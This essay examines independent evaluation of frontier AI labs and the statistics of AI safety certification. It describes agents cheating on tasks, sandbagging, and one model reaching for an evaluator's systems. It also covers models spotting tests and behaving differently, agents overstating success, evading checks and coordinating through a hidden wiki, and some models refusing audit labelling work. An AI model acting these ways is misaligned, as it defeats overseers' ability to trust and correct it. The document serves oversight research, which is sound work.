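Outside evaluations can be published with less redaction than this. In the spring of 2026 METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from cases noted in the report, no company redacted anything important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because evidence about how a company speeds up its research would show others much of how to do the same.

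Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, according to Brinsa. The second reason carries weight for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast, because publishing the details might speed up every developer. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would redact the same details and could give the same reason.

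Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo goes too far, because a report with no redactions could tell attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. Edwards identifies the weak point in Amodei's rule, which bars Anthropic from redacting a finding because it is unfavourable but lets it redact proprietary information. If an evaluator found that a cheap training shortcut makes a model conceal its mistakes, the finding would be unfavourable and the shortcut would be proprietary, and the company would decide which description applied.

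Someone other than the company could decide what to redact. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator that read both versions could confirm that each redaction protected a real secret, or order the company to restore a passage. Another option is to delay publication, since a valuable training method may be common knowledge a year later. But a year is a long time to wait for evidence about a company that may be working twice as fast as before.

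### Is METR a meaningful check?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, for four main reasons.

The first is personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that many METR employees would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has written two critical reviews despite these ties, but the reviews can't show whether it would have been harsher without the ties.

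The second concern is money. Gyges argues that METR can't be independent of developers while it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars from them. Gyges also traces grants back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If the $10 million is part of that, it makes up about a seventh, so losing it would hurt METR but wouldn't force it to close.

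METR is also much smaller than Anthropic. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Chiodo says that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Six people can't meet that standard, but whether they need to depends on the question. Two and a half people were enough to produce a useful, if imprecise, estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was going, but they could not have checked whether the whole company kept its safety commitments. METR can probably afford to grow, since $71 million would pay for more than 230 specialists for a year at $300,000 each, if it could find them.

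Gyges thinks the fourth problem, withdrawal, matters least, but it may be the hardest to fix. Anthropic can end the arrangement, and METR's staff know it, whereas a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave. Anthropic would face public criticism if it ended the arrangement, because it promised this access publicly and signed the White House accord. But it could instead refuse a few requests or answer them slowly, and readers would have trouble telling obstruction from ordinary caution. A contract could reduce the risk by requiring several months' notice and letting METR publish a list of refused requests.

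METR wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. So Gyges's sharpest complaint is about Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. METR's team are more accurately described as investigators whom Anthropic has invited in. They can find and publish things that nobody else could, as they did with the two versions of the risk report, but they can't make the company act on them.

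### Working alongside the people you assess

Close access can weaken an evaluator's independence. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

The banking precedent supports them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia professor David Beim to examine its supervision of large banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. The supervisors were public officials with legal powers and salaries the banks could not change, so formal independence doesn't prevent capture.

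The usual remedy is to rotate evaluators, but a new evaluator needs weeks to learn how a company's systems work, and METR has few people to rotate. A less demanding safeguard would be to have some of the team collect evidence inside the company, while colleagues who had never met Anthropic's staff challenged the conclusions before publication. Brinsa notes that METR's own team was not unanimous on the figure of "about twice". Publishing such disagreements, with the reasons on each side, would show readers that the evaluators were still questioning one another's conclusions.

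### Reading a report with hidden evidence

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She wrote that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. She thinks a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret that incident about as well as she can. Outside readers can't do the same with the November estimate, published six weeks later, so they have to trust both METR's honesty and its judgement.

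How much this weakens the report depends on how good a reader thinks the evaluator is. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic's research has sped up a lot or only a little. A competent evaluator would report a large speed-up 80% of the time if there was one, and 20% of the time if there wasn't. After reading such a report, the reader should be 80% sure. Now suppose that, with the evidence hidden, the reader sees a one in four chance that the evaluator's judgement is no better than a coin toss. The figure becomes

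0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%.

The report is still informative, but a reader who trusted METR's judgement less would learn less from it and could not check whether that distrust was fair.

People often trust a finding more when it goes against the interests of whoever controlled the evidence, but that test is difficult to apply here. Proof of fast, AI-driven research might bring stricter regulation, so Anthropic had a reason to play it down. But a company preparing to sell its shares also benefits if investors believe it's pulling ahead. The comparison of the two versions of the risk report is more convincing, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from letting METR show that its public wording was too reassuring.

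Readers also need METR's own wording, because news summaries can leave out its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the result as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range, from 1.3 to 3. When the evidence is hidden, the range is one of the few signs of how strong it was.

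Later model releases can partly make up for the missing evidence. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, the models it releases in 2027 should improve faster than the old trend, and anyone will be able to test them. A few such checks would give METR a track record, though Anthropic could make them unreliable by keeping its best models for internal use.

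## Whether test evidence can support a safety certificate

METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3 times, and it was still useful. A certificate leaves less room for doubt, because people who rely on one usually want a yes or a no. A hospital, insurer or regulator could reasonably trust a certificate that an AI system is safe if five conditions held:

1. The claim is precise enough for evidence to prove it wrong.
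2. The tests measure what the claim is about.
3. The system behaves in the tests as it does in use.
4. There are enough tests to rule out failures at the rate that matters.
5. The system stays the same afterwards.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates avoid most of these conditions, because they cover how a company manages AI and not how its systems behave.

### A precise claim

No evidence could establish that a general-purpose model is "safe", because nobody has a complete list of the things it must never do. An assessor can test a claim only if it specifies the system and its version, the users, the harm, a maximum rate and a period. For example, the claim could be that from January to June, version 4 of a customer-service agent will show one customer's data to another in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations.

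The hospital's X-ray tool is an easier case. Suppose the claim is that it flags at least 95% of abnormal scans from the hospital's own machines. If the tool missed 12 out of 400 abnormal scans, an assessor could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%. Where one scan in ten is abnormal, finding 400 abnormal scans would take about 4,000 scans. Two radiologists who each spent three minutes on every scan would need a combined 400 hours to label them, which is expensive but possible.

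Frontier audits have no equivalent, and Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous one involves.

### Tests that measure the claim

A test score can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 records of AI agents at work, including 103 in which an agent cheated without being told to. In one, an agent asked to make a training script run faster skipped the training and handed in the original model under a new name. A scorer that checked only the speed and the final model would have recorded an excellent result.

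Low scores can mislead too. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The score would have shown a failed task, although the model's attempt to reach those systems was much more relevant to safety.

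Tests are also better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability, which takes only one success, than that it lacks one. Even a hundred failures may only mean that the testers used poor tools or that the model held back. METR searched its records for unprompted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found no severe examples. It had to instruct models to sandbag to get enough cases to study. This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but METR adds that some sandbagging probably leaves no trace in a transcript.

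Two independent teams can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. If one finds 20 ways to break a system, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the usual estimate of the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the two teams have found 25 weaknesses, so about five remain. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so more than five probably remain.

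Researchers at Anthropic similarly warn that when two models fail at different rates in their own audits, the auditors may not have found the scenario that would make the better one fail. They add that a failure matters only if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails at random in a share p of its uses. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

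(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. A chatbot with ten million uses a day could then fail anywhere from zero to 10,000 times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, the assessor would need 30 million clean tests. A single failure in n tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These figures hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 tests are variations on only 60 scenarios, the bound could be as high as 5%.

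Attackers don't use a system at random, either. If one wording in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it. But once somebody finds that wording and posts it online, anyone can use it. The bound is therefore some evidence about accidents in ordinary use, but very little about deliberate misuse.

If the previous version ran for a year with hardly any failures and the new one is almost identical, an assessor could reasonably expect similar results, but 3/n doesn't account for that earlier record. This reasoning works well for a small software fix but is much weaker for a newly trained model, because the tests are partly meant to establish how closely it resembles the old one.

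### When the model recognises the test

Suppose the model detects 90% of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Only about 300 of the 3,000 clean tests then provide any evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The bound rises to 3/300, or 1%, which is up to 100,000 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Most failures a day that the tests can't rule out | The same, if the model recognises 90% of tests |
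|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 | 10 |

If a model recognizes 99% of tests as tests, 3,000 tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 10% on its failure rate. If it recognizes all of them, no number of such tests would help. The assessor doesn't know what share the model recognizes.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with this kind of fault. Their software detected the laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, whereas an AI model can learn in training to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

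In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding work, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where each transcript came from. The area under the curve, the measure from the sepsis example, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In every family of closed models, the newest model tested did best, and companies have released several newer models since.

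The 90% in the calculation above is therefore plausible. If Opus 4.6's ratings of tests and of real conversations followed bell curves of equal width, it could recognise 90% of tests, but it would also mistake about a third of real conversations for tests. It would then behave well in those conversations too, which would lower the bound from 1% to about 0.7%.

But the study measured only whether models can answer the question when asked. During a task, a model may never consider the question, or may not act on the answer. The results also depend on the sample. Every model that Li and colleagues checked for this rated real conversations written by Claude as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote the conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores.

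If a model's answers show no sign that it suspects a test, that is only weak evidence that it has mistaken the test for real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines the internal activity of six open-weight models. In each, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an area under the curve above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did.

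Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an opinion on a frontier model's alignment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Financial auditors also decline to give an opinion when they can't get enough evidence. Doing so is more useful than issuing a pass that nobody can interpret.

Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem adjusted the internal activity of open models to make them more or less aware of being tested. A forum post of the same title reports that the model QwQ's compliance with harmful requests rose from 36.2% to 56.3% when the researchers increased its awareness, perhaps because it took the requests to be harmless exercises. Another model, Qwen3, became more willing to comply when they suppressed its awareness.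 A test could therefore make QwQ look more dangerous than it is and Qwen3 look safer, so an assessor can't apply one standard correction to every model's results.

A single test cannot measure evaluation awareness in general. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of it across 37 open models, and only one of 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. If a developer reports a low score on one measure, readers can infer little about the model's scores on the others.

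The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) score how realistic a prompt looks and then rewrite it to resemble real use. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme gave an automated auditor the instructions, tools and code of real deployments. Its scenarios then won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the models' cheating rate didn't change significantly. Recognising a test may have made little difference to whether the models cheated, or they may still have recognised the tests.

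### Who the model thinks is asking

A model's behavior may also depend on who the user appears to be. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, Transluce, August 2026) tested Claude on the same tasks with 280 user identities. Seventy were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers. Another 70 had the same employers but invented names, 70 were celebrities from other fields, and 70 were ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's name, email address and profession through the programming agent Claude Code, which already gives the model the user's email address in normal use.

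Each identity went through 100 items in each set-up. Claude predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and dealt with borderline requests. With well-known AI people, its average results differed from those for ordinary users as follows:

- Its confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points.
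- Its grades fell by 0.11 points out of ten.
- It reasoned before answering 4 points more often in the ethical dilemmas.

These averages are small, but Claude treated some individuals very differently. It gave Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, substantive help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often than average. Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, got such help 13 points less often than average. If the two had tested Claude under their own names, their results would have differed by about 21 points on identical requests.

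The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 became less confident in their own predictions than they were with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount. Explicit mentions of the user in the models' reasoning have become rarer. Recognition of the user was mentioned in 64% of GLM-4.6's reasoning and 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but in under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

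None of this shows that models hide dangerous behaviour from safety researchers. Two of the four tasks asked Claude to predict its own behaviour, and its predictions may not match what it does. In practice, though, models are likely to recognise evaluators, and many tests use invented names and companies that don't resemble anyone's real work. Evaluators can partly solve this problem with little extra work by running the same tests under a range of ordinary identities and reporting how much the results vary.

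### Changes after the test

A certificate covers the system the assessor tested. Cryptographic or hardware evidence can show that the deployed model and its settings match the ones tested, but some systems change as people use them. Claude Code, for example, can build up memory files about its user, so after six months each customer may have a slightly different system even without an update.

A safety certificate can also become misleading through no fault of the vendor. A chatbot that resisted every known attack in March may fail against a new one published in April.

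### Using AI to do the checking

If a credible certificate takes hundreds of thousands of tests, people can't read all the results. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested whether AI models can do it for them. The study used METR's MALT records, in which human reviewers had already identified misbehaviour, and repeated METR's original test with five models. METR had used two of them, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and the other three were newer: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of Anthropic's stronger models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the records, which would limit their use as auditors.

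The best AI auditors caught nearly all the cheating and about 80% of the sandbagging when the threshold was set so that 5% of innocent records raised an alarm. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% for GPT-5 on cheating and 71–81% for sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is a less reliable guide to real cases because most of the examples came from models that METR had told to underperform, and METR then edited the instruction out of their reasoning. METR also found that detecting sandbagging depended heavily on seeing that reasoning, which outside auditors don't always get.

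The false alarms are a bigger problem than the misses. Suppose a company has a million records, of which 1,000 contain serious misbehaviour. An auditor that catches 98% and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would produce

980 real cases and 49,950 false alarms.

At 15 minutes per record, sorting the records would take one person about 12,700 hours, or seven years of work. False alarms make up a smaller share of flagged records when misbehaviour is more common. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The same error rates would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of records were bad.

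Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. When misbehaviour is rare, though, a small error in the auditor's assumed false-alarm rate can distort the estimate. If the auditor flags 7% of records, its error rates, including a 5% false-alarm rate, imply that about 2.2% are really bad. If the true false-alarm rate is 6%, the correct figure is half that, 1.1%. Somebody therefore has to measure the error rates on the company's own records. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,010 labelled samples for measuring false alarms and missed cases, but error rates from a benchmark may not carry over to a particular company.

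Human auditors also have to notice what the AI leaves out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test of Anthropic's own audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were which. He classified all five correctly, which had about a 3% chance of happening if he had tossed a coin for each. The automated auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it summarized them together.

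This is encouraging for audits that combine people and AI, but the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did and did not have to be good at recognising tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the remaining problem of ruling out serious faults that an audit didn't find. Planting known faults shows whether auditors can find faults of that kind, but real faults may be different.

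Longer investigations are harder for AI. *How good are slop-vestigators?* gave twelve models the records of a real incident, in which OpenAI agents had communicated through an obscure wiki, and compared their reports with one by human investigators. The best model, Opus 5, averaged 51.5% on a score based mainly on how many of 38 findings it covered. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. This was also true when the researchers changed the records to point to Anthropic, so the study found no clear sign that the models were protecting OpenAI. The models worked from a fixed set of records, whereas METR's investigators at OpenAI had to notice that their first set was too narrow and ask for more.

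So people still have to decide what evidence is missing, read the most suspicious records themselves and check a random sample of those that the AI passed. That sample must be large to show that the AI missed very few cases. In the earlier example of a million records, the AI auditor passes about 949,000. A person who reads 300 of them and finds no misbehaviour can conclude only that fewer than 1%, or about 9,500, contain any. To confirm that the AI missed fewer than 100 cases, people would have to read about 28,500 records and find no misbehaviour.

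### Aircraft, medical devices and kettles

Other industries issue safety certificates that people rely on every day, such as those for kettles. A kettle can shock or scald someone or start a fire, and published standards set a test for each danger. Kettles of the same model are nearly identical, and a kettle can't detect that it is being tested. Certifiers such as UL also visit factories unannounced to check that the manufacturer hasn't changed the design.

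Aviation is a better comparison for rare disasters. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such reliability for software. Aviation makes up for this limit with backup systems, strict rules for developing software, and analysis of how each part can fail.

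Much of that doesn't transfer to AI. Engineers can trace how a stuck valve affects an aircraft, but they can't yet do the same for most of what a large model has learned. Backups help only if they fail for different reasons, and a second copy of the same model will often make the same mistake. Safety assumptions can be wrong even in aviation. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in one of its flight-control systems. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

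Medical device regulation is the closest model for the X-ray tool. US regulators have authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, each for a stated use. A manufacturer can also get advance approval for specified changes, along with the tests that each change must pass, so an update doesn't always need a new application. This works because each device has a defined use. A general-purpose chatbot may read X-rays, write software and give legal advice, and each use would need its own claim and tests.

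### Narrow claims, expiry dates and monitoring

Defenders of AI certification can accept all this and reply that certifiers should claim less. A narrow claim, such as the one about the X-ray tool, can meet all five conditions. But a buyer who sees "certified" may never read the scope. Certifiers could reduce this problem by printing the main exclusions on the certificate.

Expiry dates deal with gradual change, such as new machines and new patients, but a year is far too long for a model that its developer updates every month. Certificates also need automatic withdrawal, which Brundage and colleagues want for audits, after events such as a new model version, a new tool or a serious incident. The assessor can list these events in advance and test the riskiest ones first.

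A major advantage of continuous monitoring over testing is the amount of data. A chatbot with ten million uses a day reaches 30 million in three days, so three days without a failure would support the claim that no laboratory could practically test. The data also come from real use, which fits the view of Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, who tells Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being audited.

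But somebody has to notice the failures. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of 10 million daily uses would raise 500,000 false alarms a day. Some models can also evade monitors. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how oversight could get worse as systems take on longer tasks.

Monitoring can still find problems that tests miss. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2% of them, and severe cases of agents evading checks in a similar share. An assessor could check a test's validity by using it to predict such rates before release, then comparing the predictions with real use. If the predictions were repeatedly close, a good test score would be much stronger evidence of how an agent will behave in real use.

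Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. A developer can limit the damage from such problems by releasing a system in stages. After 100,000 uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in 100,000, so a second stage of the same size should produce no more than about three failures on average. Staged release is sensible for mistakes that a company can apologise for and repair, but it doesn't help where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

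### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each and lists the assumptions. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent won't send customers' passwords to outsiders. Its safety case could make four smaller claims:

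- The agent works on a machine that holds no customer passwords.
- That machine can connect only to approved addresses.
- A monitor checks everything the agent sends.
- Engineers can cut off the agent within ten minutes of an alarm.

An assessor can check the first two by inspecting the machine, regardless of how the model responds to being tested. Safety cases are attractive for AI mainly because part of the argument no longer depends on the model behaving well.

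The company can then estimate the remaining risk. If passwords end up on the machine by mistake in one session in 1,000, and the monitor misses 20% of attempts to send them, there should be at most one leak in 5,000 sessions, even if the agent tries every time. This calculation is valid only if the two faults are independent. If the filter on the machine misses an unusual password format, the monitor may well miss it too, and the leak rate would then be close to one in 1,000.

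Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the fire hazard. An AI developer that writes its own safety case has the same temptation to assume its system is safe. One remedy is to pay a second team to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous, and to publish both cases.

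A safety case makes the weakest step in the argument easier to find, but doesn't supply the missing evidence. If a case for a frontier model includes the step "the model does not pursue hidden goals", the assessor still has to rely on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

### What an assessor could certify today

The following claims run from the easiest to certify to the hardest.

| Claim | Could an assessor certify it? | Why |
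|---|---|---|
| The hospital is running the model version that the assessor tested | Yes, if the provider supports the technical checks | The claim is exact and doesn't depend on how the model behaves |
| The developer's safety team approved every release last year | Yes | An auditor can compare a complete list of releases with the approvals |
| This version of the X-ray tool flags at least 95% of abnormal scans on this hospital's machines | Yes, until the tool, machines or patients change | A few thousand labelled scans are enough |
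| The coding agent can't reach customer passwords | Yes, for a fixed set-up | Most of the evidence comes from the machine, not the model |
| The chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary health conversations | Only provisionally | It needs realistic tests, an agreed definition of dangerous advice and monitoring after release |
| The model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack | No, though an assessor can report that skilled testers failed to make it do so | Better tools or a new attack could reveal an ability that the testers missed |
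| The model has no hidden goals | No | No settled test exists, and the model may recognise the ones that do |
| The model will never cause a catastrophe | No | Nobody can test every future use, and even millions of clean trials leave some risk |

Better methods could move the health claim up the table soonest. Doctors can agree on what counts as dangerous advice for a list of common conditions, and an assessor can, with patients' consent, take test questions from real conversations. Having no failures on 3,000 independent questions would be just enough to support the claim, provided the model didn't behave differently because it was being tested. The assessor could check that assumption by comparing the test results with a sample of real conversations from the first weeks after release.

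The claim about cyberattacks is harder to improve because it depends on what the most determined user can get out of the model over its whole lifetime. An assessor can honestly certify a narrower claim, for example that five experts with full access and a stated budget spent 200 hours on the task and failed. An insurer could use that statement to set a price, and could ask for a new test when better tools appear.
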